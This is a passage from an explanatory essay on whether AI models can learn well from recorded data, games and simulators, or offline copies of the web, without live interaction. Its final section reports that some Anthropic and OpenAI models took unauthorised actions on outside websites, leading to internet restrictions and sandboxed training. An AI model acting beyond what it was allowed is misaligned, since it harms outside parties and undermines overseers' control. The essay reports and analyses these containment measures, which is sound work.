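| Experienced through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced by moving the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were in the qualities that people associate with sight. This suggests that pictures can supply part of what text leaves out, although a model trained on stored pictures is still a passive learner. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI had not made public, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

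People don't agree perfectly about these ratings either. For sight, touch, taste and hand movements, GPT-4's ratings matched individual people's about as closely as people's ratings matched one another. For smell, hearing and movements of other parts of the body, GPT-4's ratings matched less closely than that.

A model might do badly at rating leg movements because it has no legs, or because people rarely write about what their legs are doing. In the second case, better descriptions or recordings could help. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

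*The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which 21 models had to come up with properties of abstract concepts themselves. No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, while the ceiling for human agreement was above 0.9. The models came closer to people when they only had to give ratings, a task that tells the model which quality to consider. The researchers also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that correspond to kinds of bodily and social experience. The models therefore seem to have learned some of this information from text without drawing on it as people do.

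### One child's view, and video without words

Language models are trained on far more language than any child hears. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on only 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months.

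The network received video frames paired with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. It was trained much like the networks that learned from the timing of a chick's images, except that it matched pictures with the words spoken at the same moment. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the correct picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could also apply some words to pictures of objects unlike those in the recordings. Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, notes that it had trouble naming objects in unfamiliar scenes. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models could make meaningful generalisations from less input than they get.

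Unlike the octopus, this network could see the things that people were talking about. But the child had turned his head towards those things and picked some of them up, and adults often name whatever a child is already looking at. Like the networks trained on what a simulated chick saw, the network learned from movements it did not control. The study shows that this record is enough to learn the names of many objects. It doesn't show that the child could have learned them while sitting still, because sitting still would have changed the recordings.

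Models can learn some physics from video without any words. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) adapted a test that psychologists use on babies. They showed each model possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured how far the model's predictions were from what happened. Models that predicted an abstract summary of the next part of the video distinguished the two. Models that predicted individual pixels did little better than chance, as did language models that could also process video. So how a passive learner trains can matter as much as the recordings it gets.

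To control something, a model also has to learn what its commands will do. In 2025, Assran and colleagues at Meta described V-JEPA 2, which they trained first on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms at work. They used it to control arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data, and the arms could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. The model needed very little data on actions and their results, and that data came from other robots.

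### What the records owe to other people's actions

These experiments refute the claim that a learner must act in a world to form any useful model of it. They don't show that intelligence could arise without interaction, because the models learned from records of interaction, such as the moves Othello players made and the turns taxis made. Ordinary text contains the results of far more activity. A recipe gives an oven temperature because earlier cooks burned or undercooked the dish, and a repair manual lists the faults that mechanics found by taking machines apart.

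A pretrained model therefore hasn't interacted with the world itself, but it has learned from records of other people's interactions. Some of these records include the results of interventions, which observation alone generally can't supply. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a passive learner can even learn a method of experimenting from such data. In this respect the model is more like a student who has spent years in a library than like Genie, who had neither conversation nor books. Nobody can test a language model trained on data that doesn't depend on anyone's actions, because writing is itself an action.

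Records also have gaps that acting would fill. Few people write down how tightly to hold a wet glass, because their readers already know. The weak results for words about movement are consistent with text leaving out much of this knowledge. Records also lack answers to questions that their authors never thought to investigate. A learner with its own environment could try an action and see what happens.

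### Why the strongest models cannot settle the question

We can't judge passive learning by the frontier models of 2026, because their developers train them on text and images and then add reinforcement learning, which is active learning. If one of these models can repair a program, we can't tell from its score how much of the skill came from reading about programs and how much from practice at repairing them. Even the older models in Xu's study were not purely passive learners, because OpenAI had used people's judgements of their answers to adjust them.

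A fairer comparison would test the same model on the same tasks immediately after pretraining and again after reinforcement learning. Even then, the pretrained model might score badly on tasks it can do, because it has only learned to continue text and may respond to a question with more questions. Similarly, an isolated monkey may fail a puzzle because the apparatus frightens it. Worked examples in the prompt reduce this problem but may also reveal part of the method. Text from today's web also complicates the comparison, since it includes writing by earlier models that had learned partly by acting.

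## AI agents trained inside games and simulators

A program that teaches itself a board game has no records to learn from, so studying it can show what a learner gains from acting in a closed environment and what it still lacks.

### Learning from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero, the program that Yudkowsky cited against Chollet, started as a neural network with random parameters. For any Go position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The program plays both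 sides in this way until the game ends. Training then moves the network's estimate towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards those from the search. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

The training penalty for each position is (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, *v* is the network's prediction of *z*, π is the search's probability for each move, and *p* is the network's. If the network gave *v* = 0.2 and the player won, the first part is 0.64, and it falls to 0.04 if training raises *v* to 0.8. The second part has the same form as the penalty in language-model pretraining, but its target comes from the program's own search instead of human writing.

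After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which had trained for months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had used human data. The researchers also trained a similar network to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard human sequences and some new ones, though not in the order people learn them. For example, human beginners learn early about ladders, which are zigzag captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them late.

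In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It also won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a leading shogi program. Some chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

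A perfect simulator made this possible. AlphaZero used the exact rules of the game to work out the position after each simulated move, recognise the end of a game and score it. A computer can apply these rules millions of times with little computation and without error. The rules are also useful after training, because the program needs them to look ahead during play. The larger AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. MuZero, a successor, learned its own model of how a game works, but it still trained on games whose results came from the real rules.

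*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, says that AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. The generality is limited to the method. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. Self-play refutes the idea that a learner needs live contact with the outside world to exceed human skill, but it doesn't show that a closed world can produce broad intelligence, since a chessboard contains nothing to learn about except chess.

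### When the simulator is slightly wrong

A robot can't make 44 million attempts in nine hours, so its developers often train its control program in a simulator. But nobody can write down exact rules for how a soft fingertip grips a block, so the simulator differs from the real environment. Researchers call this difference the reality gap.

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a controller for a five-fingered robot hand in a simulator (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). The hand had to turn a block on its palm to one given orientation after another until it dropped the block. Tendons move the real hand's fingers, but the simulator applied forces directly to the joints. It also treated every surface as perfectly rigid. A controller trained in it could easily come to rely on features that the real hand doesn't have.

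The researchers responded by training the controller in many different simulators, a method known as domain randomisation. At the start of each attempt, the program picked new physical properties at random. Friction ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times its usual value, and the weight of the block and fingers from 0.5 to 1.5 times. The program also varied gravity slightly, delayed some commands, gave the block small random pushes, and changed the colours and lighting for the part of the system that used cameras. A controller that copes with all these versions is more likely to cope with the real hand, which is like one more version. The controller also had a memory, so it could estimate from its first few movements how heavy the block was or how fast a finger could move, and adjust.

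Training on 384 computers gave the controller about two years of simulated experience every hour. When it was moved to the real hand with no further training, it completed a median of 13 rotations before dropping the block. A controller trained without randomisation typically completed none. So training in many varied, inaccurate simulations can prepare a learner for the real world better than training in a single simulation that is nearly accurate. But the simulator also restricted which senses the controller could use. The researchers left out the real hand's touch sensors because the readings depended on air pressure, temperature and other things that they could not simulate well.

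*Physical AI* (2026) divides the reality gap into four parts. The simulator may get the physics wrong, misrepresent what the sensors report, or leave out objects and situations that the robot will meet. It may also count something as a success that would fail in reality, such as a part pushed in to the right depth that would not stay there. Simulators for software agents can have this scoring problem too, since it doesn't depend on physics. All four get worse once the robot acts, because each error affects what it does next, as with the copier that drifts off the road.

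*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, concludes that randomisation can reduce every kind of reality gap. But a controller that must suit every version of the world may not suit any of them perfectly. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) notes that controllers trained this way tend to do worse in the target environment than those adapted to it, for instance with some data from the real robot. Another weakness, according to Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, is that each attempt usually uses only one version of the world. They had a robot practise catching by choosing movements that would work for a set of versions at once, and ten versions could be enough. The robot could then catch reliably in reality without more training.

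Robots trained in simulators now handle objects fairly well. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports an average success rate of 78.2% on six real dexterous tasks, with a gap of only 8.3% between simulation and reality. The system used large pretrained models to guide how the simulation was randomised, so it combined learning from recorded data with practice in simulation. In table tennis, Sony's robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025 but lost both matches against professionals, according to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that Ace has since beaten professionals.

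An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026), says that the developers of the robot Ace used simulation and randomisation to handle the brief, sensitive moment when the bat hits the ball. It also describes a humanoid robot that kept up tennis rallies of more than 20 exchanges with people in August 2026. In that robot's simulator, the bounciness of the ball varied only between 0.71 and 0.79. Engineers had to know which quantities to vary and by how much, so these robots relied on measurements of the world that people had already made and put into the simulator, and did not discover physics in isolation.

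### Practising inside a model learned from recordings

For many environments, nobody can write a simulator by hand, but a program may be able to learn one from recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tried this with Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools in a large, randomly generated world. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

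Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' actions. It first learned a world model that predicts the next video frame from the previous frames and the action. Next, it learned to imitate what players did on a given task and to predict when they would succeed. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own world model, which predicted the consequences and reward of each action. It never interacted with the real game during training.

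The researchers then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long sessions of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of sessions and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. In the main comparison, the strongest agent that only imitated players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. That agent started from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images. Some of Dreamer 4's advantage came from its world model, since imitation also worked better when the agent started from that model. Practice inside the model improved results further, especially on the harder steps, which the agent also reached sooner.

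The world model could have made the same mistake as the model with the prize and the frog, which treated an action as evidence of what a player knew. Hafner and colleagues guarded against a similar mistake. They built the network so that the agent's current task could not influence its predictions about the game, which depended only on what had happened and what the agent did. They also trained it to predict ordinary stretches of play instead of favouring successful ones, because a model that had mostly seen success would be too optimistic.

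The researchers tested the world model directly by asking a person to play inside it. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the new model could take only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

The model needed surprisingly few recordings of actions. When the researchers kept the key presses for only 100 hours of video, its predictions of what actions would do were 85% as good as with the full record on one measure of image quality, and just as good on another. It could also predict the effects of actions in two strange regions of the game for which it had seen video but no key presses. The model therefore learned most of what it knew about the game from watching, and needed only a small amount of data on actions to connect this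 knowledge to the controls.

An earlier version, Dreamer 3, had found diamonds by playing the real game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of Dreamer 3 found them within 100 million steps, without any human data. The two agents used different controls, so we can't compare their success rates. Dreamer 3 had to explore for itself, whereas Dreamer 4 could use the exploration of the people in the recordings. If none of those people had dug deep enough to find a diamond, Dreamer 4's model would have had no basis for predicting that diamonds were there.

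### Whether practice adds ability or brings it out

Language models can practise in a much simpler closed environment made up of problems and a program that checks the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. The problems were mainly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the training program scored them for correctness and for following a simple format.

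The size of each adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the others in its group. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which four are correct and score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The program subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. It then makes the steps in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem.

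DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. The model began to write much longer solutions and to go back over its steps, although nobody had given it examples of doing so. Its solutions could be hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

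In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned whether this kind of training creates new ability. They compared several models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at the same problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

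The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and eventually solved more of the problems. Suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. It will average 10% with one attempt, but with 256 it will almost certainly solve all ten. If training makes it solve eight every time and the other two never, it will score 80% however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of solutions they tried. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new solutions.

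Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue's team read some solutions by hand and found correct reasoning for most of the hard problems they checked. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) replied with a measure that counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and on this measure the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of problems, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt.

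Yue's result is therefore better evidence about the training they examined than about a limit on reinforcement learning. Their explanation is still plausible for short training, because a model that never produces a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. Bringing out an ability the model already has can also matter a great deal in practice, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't pick the one good solution out of 256. For the developmental claim, the results suggest that a model can acquire many parts of reasoning by passive learning and then needs practice to use them reliably. The models practiced only with an answer checker, which marked their answers right or wrong but gave them no information about the world.

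### Unfamiliar games

AlphaZero had millions of games to learn one set of rules, while a person given a new game usually works out what to do in a few minutes. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 to test this ability in AI systems. It consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people.

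In the April revision of its paper, the foundation reported that the best score by a leading model at the time of release was 0.50%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July it reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model, manages what it can remember and carries out its moves. The model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing a model's context, the material it can take into account at one time. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other scores because the standard harness is the same for every company's model.

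Current models can therefore learn a good deal from acting in an unfamiliar environment, even though their parameters don't change while they play. The difference between the two scores shows how much this depends on what a system remembers from its earlier moves, such as which doors were locked. As with other frontier models, we can't tell how much of Astra's ability came from text and how much from practice, and some of that practice may have resembled the test games. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and the foundation doesn't claim that a high score amounts to general intelligence.

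### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can't take AI much further. They said developers were running out of good human data, and that in fields such as mathematics and science, new discoveries lie outside what people have already written. A model trained on the thinking of a thousand years ago would explain the physical world as people did then, and to discover their mistakes it would need to make predictions, act and observe the results. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning over months or years and receive rewards from measurable effects in their environment, such as a user's heart rate or a material's strength, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer.

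One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. After training on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, it generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step. This supports learning from experience, but the experience took place in a closed environment with exact rules, as AlphaZero's did. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained in simulators succeeded at closed problems but failed to progress to open-ended ones. Their proposal for solving this is mostly a plan. Agents that learn from laboratory experiments or clinical trials will have to wait for the results, because these can't run thousands of times faster than reality.

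In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) also aim for a system that learns for itself, but they think it needs observation as much as action. Learning by trial and error works well when there are few possible actions and the learner can easily keep track of the situation, as in chess. A robot may have hundreds of joints and directions of movement to control, so most random attempts will teach it nothing. By observing, it can learn to group many movements into a few useful skills and build a world model for planning. Action also helps observation, because a learner that can move can go and look at whatever it predicts badly. Dreamer 4 is a good example of observation helping action.

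Direct evidence for the second kind is harder to interpret. Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* reported in 2022 that an agent that could interact with simulated rooms became nearly 12% more accurate at detecting objects than one trained in the usual way. But such an agent also gets more views of each object. To find out whether choosing the movements mattered, researchers would have to give the same views to a passive learner, as Held and Hein tried to do with their kittens.

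Dupoux and colleagues also object that reinforcement learning requires a well-defined reward, which real situations rarely provide. Evolving agents instead of training them may avoid this problem. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulated worlds at Harvard's Kempner Institute where simple agents had to find food and water to survive. The agents got no reward or training and changed only through random mutations when they reproduced. Agents that could sense direction reliably evolved to make long trips between water and food. In small worlds, useful behaviour often appeared and then vanished by chance, whereas large worlds supported bigger populations and were more stable. Behaviour that nobody specified can therefore arise in a closed world, if the world is large enough and the agents can sense what matters. However, finding water on a grid is very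 far from reasoning, and the researchers don't know how much larger the world would have to be for reasoning to evolve.

The programme Dupoux and colleagues propose would depend on simulators. They want an outer process, modelled on evolution, to improve the way agents learn over their lifetimes. Each lifetime gives that process only one data point, so developers would have to run millions of simulated lives faster than real time. The simulators would need to be realistic and varied and include other agents to learn from, which is difficult at that scale. The researchers think fully autonomous, broad learning is probably decades away. They wrote this in March 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores have risen rapidly since then, which is a reason to doubt long estimates, but it doesn't refute this one, because a model that masters a game by keeping track of its moves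 has not changed its parameters.

### Early damage and lost plasticity in neural networks

Neural networks may have sensitive periods too. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto looked for them in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, first released in 2017. They trained networks to recognise objects in small photographs, which they blurred at first to imitate the vision of a child born with cataracts. They later removed the blur and trained the networks on clear images for another 160 passes through the data.

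A network trained only on clear images made errors on about 6% of test images. If the training images were blurred for more than the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, the final network was clearly worse, and after 140 blurred passes its error rate was over 18%. The same amount of blur did less harm later in training. Networks that began with upside-down images or swapped category labels recovered fully once the researchers corrected the problem. The harm therefore depended on what kind of experience was missing. Blur removes fine detail, which the early layers of a network learn to detect, while turning an image upside down leaves that detail in place.

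Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. The network learns little from noise, which contains no information about objects, but blurred images train it to work without fine detail. Achille and colleagues compare this with animals raised in complete darkness, whose sensitive period for vision can last longer than usual. If the same holds for other kinds of learning, using a misleading simulator early in training could be worse than using no simulator.

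A second kind of damage comes from too much learning. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and their colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell a new pair of object types apart in photographs. Its accuracy was as high as 89% on early tasks but had dropped to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a far simpler network with no hidden layers. The researchers tested the network on the task it had most recently practised, so the drop showed that it had become worse at learning, not just that it had forgotten old tasks. Many of its units had stopped responding to anything. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals kept the network able to learn.

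The experiment with blur resembles the human case fairly closely, at least for vision. The children in Project Prakash who gained sight around the age of ten learned to recognise objects, but their vision was still blurred. The parallel is weaker for the children in Romanian orphanages, who lacked responsive adults rather than visual detail. The loss that Dohare's team found is less like a sensitive period, because it depends on how much the network has already learned rather than on missing something at a particular stage. An isolated child, by contrast, has had too little to learn from.

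Both experiments used image networks that are tiny by current standards, and neither tested what happens when a language model goes without interaction. The usual order of training gives some indication, since language models learn only from records throughout pretraining and can still learn afterwards by practising with tools and with problems whose answers can be checked. So missing interaction at the start doesn't prevent them from benefiting from it later, though nobody has compared them with equally large models that could act from the beginning. Unlike a child's carers, developers can also save a copy of a network at any stage and, if later training reveals a problem, return to that copy and continue with different data.

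## Training frontier models without the live internet

In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced limits on where their models can act, because some of their models had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems. Anthropic's limits apply to evaluation and OpenAI's mainly to training. Isolation can stunt a model only while it is learning, so only OpenAI's limits could have that effect.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI decided

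On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on unintended actions its Claude models had taken on outside websites, with minimal real-world impact. It also disabled live internet access across its internal evaluations until it establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations*. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline, gave up others, and is reviewing its training environments separately. It is also extending its alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, to web search and computer use, so its models will continue to learn tasks that involve the web.

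A model's parameters normally stay fixed during an evaluation, so Anthropic's decision does little to limit what the model learns. Anthropic itself may learn less about the model, because testers who watch it book a ticket on a copy of a railway's website have to estimate how it would behave on the real one.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. It had also built what it calls an "offline world" of indexed and cached web content, meaning stored copies of pages that a search tool can find. OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, shows that the offline world already existed on 20 September, when OpenAI paused frontier training to improve its security. Training resumed on 1 October.

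In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI reaffirmed that frontier models should train without live internet access. It also described how a model's access widens in stages. Researchers first train and test the model in a sandbox, then OpenAI's employees use it for practical work, and finally OpenAI releases it to the public. Each step requires a safety review. A model therefore learns in a closed environment and encounters live systems afterwards, an order that should worry anyone who accepts the developmental claim.

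### What the models still receive

Pretraining uses recorded text, so it can continue as before. Removing the live internet affects reinforcement learning. The table shows how the four kinds of isolation apply to OpenAI's models at this stage.

| What a learner can be cut off from | What the models still have | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the world | Everything learned in pretraining, and cached pages to search | Pages that nobody stored, and anything newer than the stored copies |
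| Consequences of their own actions | Browsers, applications and places to run code, all of which respond | Responses that no stored page or program can give |
| Other agents | Other AI agents, where OpenAI authorises the contact | Strangers they might have met online |
| Live outside systems | Nothing | All of them |

The first three losses are partial, and a developer can reduce them by storing more pages or writing better programs, but the last is total.

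Stored pages are enough for reading and following links, but many websites also calculate a response to what the visitor enters. An agent cannot learn from a stored copy of a railway's home page which seats are free next Tuesday, so a program has to simulate the booking system. The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that OpenAI uses simulated internet environments alongside the cached pages. These simulations could provide the calculated responses for the kinds of website they cover.

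OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that makes ChatGPT search the company's indexed and cached content instead of the live web. The setting is for organisations with strict rules about handling data. This content may differ from what the models train on, but the setting suggests that OpenAI considers a stored web good enough for some paying customers' everyday searches.

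In *World of Bits* (2017), Tianlin Shi and colleagues trained agents partly on stored websites, by recording the traffic of real sites and replaying it. Those agents started from scratch and performed far worse than people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, OpenAI's staff regard the ChatGPT agent of July 2025 as a descendant of that project. The newer agent started from a pretrained model, because a model has to manage the basics of a task before reinforcement learning can improve it.

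Casey Chu, who worked on the agent, described the training as "give the model all these tools, lock it in a room, and it experiments". His team chose the tasks by working backwards from what customers would want, and scored only the outcome. The training ran on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines (simulated computers) at once, but his colleague Issa Fulford called the amount of data minuscule compared with pretraining. If the same is true of current models, most of what they know about the world comes from records, and practice teaches them how to use it. An offline training environment would then need to provide good practice, without having to contain everything the model will need to know.

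A closed environment has an advantage for this kind of training because every attempt at a task can start from the same position. This matters when a training program compares several attempts at one task, as DeepSeek's did with mathematics problems. On a live shopping site, an attempt might fail only because the item had sold out since an earlier attempt, and training would then discourage good actions.

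### The dispute over cost

OpenAI says that live internet access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", Engadget reports. It also accepts that a connection is useful for teaching web skills. These statements are compatible because a substitute for live access can be adequate without being equally effective. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", though it hasn't explained what would qualify. The plan suggests that it sees some value in live access, even if only in avoiding the expense of maintaining a copy of the web.

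In August, before it announced the offline policy, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays came partly from pausing work that used tools and deciding, one workload at a time, what could safely resume. In November it said that new safety requirements also slow the release of its models. The expense and delays come from engineering and caution, and would exist even if a model learned as much offline as online.

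Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that a more drastic measure, physically separating data centres from the internet, would require research teams to work inside them, wherever those centres are. He wasn't sure the added security would justify that burden for a company acting alone, as UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) recounts. His objection concerns researchers' working conditions rather than what a model learns, and a company can keep its models off the live web without moving its staff to data centres. OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

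According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that putting a model in a sandbox is harder than outsiders think, because training runs need many tools and resources and thousands of researchers keep creating and changing the environments. The engineer still thought the problem could be solved.

Neither Adler nor the engineer argued that a model would learn less offline. If it does, the loss is most likely to appear in complex web research, where an agent may follow dozens of links in directions no developer could predict. A stored collection has to contain whatever page the agent decides it needs. It should also contain the misleading pages the agent would have met online, because rejecting them is part of the skill. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, which is consistent with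 some web tasks being hard to copy, although the dropped evaluations may also not have been worth the effort of moving.

Zijian Chen, Xueguang Ma and colleagues (2025) showed in *BrowseComp-Plus* that at least some difficult research tasks can be done offline. They took questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test whose answers are hard to find on the web, and assembled a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The collection included the evidence for each answer and other documents that looked relevant but weren't. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a traditional search tool that matches keywords, and 70.1% with a newer tool that matches meanings. The model and the documents were the same, so the difference of about 14 percentage points came from the search tool. An offline test like this measures the model and the search tool together, and a poor tool could make a capable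 model look weak.

The researchers also had to know which documents contained the answers, which is possible for a test but not for a question nobody has answered yet.

### Learning to search from an imitation search engine

In *ZeroSearch* (2025), Hao Sun and colleagues at Alibaba replaced the web more radically, by training models to answer questions using search results invented by another language model. The model in training writes a query, and the second model writes documents that a search engine might have returned. The model in training then either searches again or gives an answer, and correct answers earn a reward.

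To prepare the second model, the researchers recorded searches on a real engine and noted which ones had led to correct answers. The model learned from these records to write either useful or useless documents, depending on the instruction. The researchers also gave it the question and the correct answer, so it could write useful documents about things it didn't know.

Training began with mostly useful documents and became harder. At step *i* of *m*, the probability of a useless document is

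*p*ᵢ = *p*ₛ + (*p*ₑ − *p*ₛ) × (*b*^(*i*/*m*) − 1)/(*b* − 1),

where *p*ₛ is the probability at the start, *p*ₑ is the probability at the end, and *b* is a constant, normally 4. If the probability rises from 0 to 0.5, for example, it is still only about 0.17 halfway through training. Most of the increase comes late, when the learner already knows how to use good documents.

An imitation search engine with 7 billion parameters trained the learner about as well as a real one did, and an imitation with 14 billion trained it better. The researchers calculated that about 64,000 queries would cost $587 through a commercial service for searching Google, compared with $71 for the computers that ran the larger imitation. An imitation can do better probably because the developer controls how hard the material is, whereas a real engine returns good and bad results in no helpful order. This explanation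 fits Smith and Gasser's lesson about incremental development.

ZeroSearch is good evidence that a model can learn to search without using the web. But most of the questions had short factual answers that a few searches could find. The imitation search engine also depended on recorded searches and on being given the answer in advance, so it could not train a model on questions whose answers nobody knows. OpenAI's cached pages are less restrictive because they are real documents and may contain answers the developer doesn't know.

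Zhaorun Chen and colleagues (2025), many of them at Meta, extended the idea from search to whole environments in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. In their system, DreamGym, a language model takes the agent's latest action, reasons about what would happen and describes the result. For instance, if the agent clicks on a product, DreamGym describes the product's page. It bases its predictions partly on recorded interactions with the environment it imitates. It also generates new tasks, favoring those at which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because the agent learns most from these.

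On WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum, agents trained in DreamGym did over 30% better than those trained by any other method the researchers compared. In environments better suited to ordinary reinforcement learning, agents trained only on DreamGym's invented experience matched agents that had practised in the environment itself. Agents that trained in DreamGym and then practised in the actual environment did over 40% better than agents trained only in the actual environment, and needed less than a tenth as much practice there.

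The last result is the most relevant to the worry about stunting. If early training in an imitation environment had damaged the agents' ability to learn, they should have gained less from later practice in the actual one. However, the actual environments were also closed. WebArena runs on the researchers' own computers, and its shop doesn't fulfil real orders. The experiment therefore compares training in an imitation of a sandbox with training in the sandbox itself, and neither agent used the live web.

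### From closed websites to live ones

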